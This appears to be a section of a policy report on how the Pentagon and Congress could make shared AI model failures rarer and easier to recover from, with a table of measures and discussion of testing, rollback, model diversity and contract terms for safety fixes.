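A government that keeps using shared models can still make joint failures rarer and easier to recover from. US rules cover only some of the ways to do this.

| Measure | Who could require it | Does anything require it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Test each variant afresh | Congress or the Pentagon | Partly: the Pentagon has a testing manual, and Congress has ordered a wider framework |
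| Give notice of known faults | Congress, or the Pentagon by contract | Only in part: two Senate bills would go further |
| Keep an older release ready | The Pentagon, with the supplier's agreement for cloud models | No public rule |
| Choose a second model with different errors | The Pentagon | No public rule, although it buys from several companies |
| Keep a way to work without AI | The Pentagon or individual commanders | No public rule specific to language models |
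| Set contract terms on fixes | The Pentagon or Congress | Unknown, because the government redacted relevant sections |

Fresh testing has the firmest legal basis. In the annual defence law passed in December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to write standards and testing procedures for AI models. Courtney notes that this framework is due by June 2027. Until then, testers rely mainly on the manual, which calls for test data independent of the contractor's training data. But the manual is not a statute, so the board that Hegseth created to remove barriers could waive it.

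Speed is the main obstacle. Courtney writes that approving software for military networks routinely takes three to six months, far longer than Hegseth's 30 days. He proposes automated checks within 72 hours for chatbots, a 15-day review for tools such as intelligence aids, and full testing for weapons and targeting. That would let the Pentagon spend its time where errors are most dangerous. The Pentagon would also need to check a model again whenever staff put it to a new use, because otherwise a chatbot that passed in 72 hours could end up helping to choose targets.

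A notice about a faulty public model is useful only if officials know which military systems depend on it. Courtney's bill of materials would identify those systems. In a statement accompanying the defence law, Congress said that the Pentagon's policies on listing software components should also apply to AI where feasible, but such statements are non-binding guidance. The July 2025 contracts require companies to brief officials on how their models perform, which may cover known faults. Besides its reporting duties, the bipartisan Senate bill from October would add voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent.

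If a new release is defective, going back to the previous one is quicker than waiting for a repair. On an isolated network, the Pentagon can do this without the supplier if it has kept the old weights and the instructions and filters used with them. With a cloud model, the supplier must keep the old release running. Going back removes defects introduced by the new release but not faults the base model has had all along, and opponents have had longer to study the old release.

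A second model helps with those older faults if it makes few of the same errors as the first. Models with different brand names can still share errors. A unit that used EdgeRunner 20B to check ChatGPT, for example, would be relying on OpenAI's training twice. A bill of materials would reveal this shared training too.

Hegseth's AI strategy may discourage staff from practising without AI. Courtney quotes a passage in which Hegseth ordered a budget review of military exercises that "do not meaningfully incorporate AI", so commanders have a reason to include AI in an exercise to protect its funding. An exercise in which the AI fails halfway through would satisfy the order and also show whether staff can still plan a route or translate a message themselves.

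Contract terms could require safety fixes without a new law. In October 2026 the General Services Administration introduced AI-specific contract rules ahead of formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The Pentagon already uses purchasing to influence how models behave. That same month, its contracting office issued guidance on applying Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" to AI purchases, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon could also set a deadline for safety fixes through its purchasing.

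The Pentagon has paid heavily for the right to repair other equipment. Dahlgren says the Army rejected a bid for a new assault aircraft that was $3.6 billion lower than the winner's, because the bidder had not met its requirements for technical maintenance data. The equivalent for AI would be access to the weights, which would let rival contractors retune a model. Dahlgren thinks companies with closed models are unlikely to agree. A more realistic clause would require the supplier to offer the Pentagon each safety fix within a set number of days of its public release, and to list everything else that changed with it.
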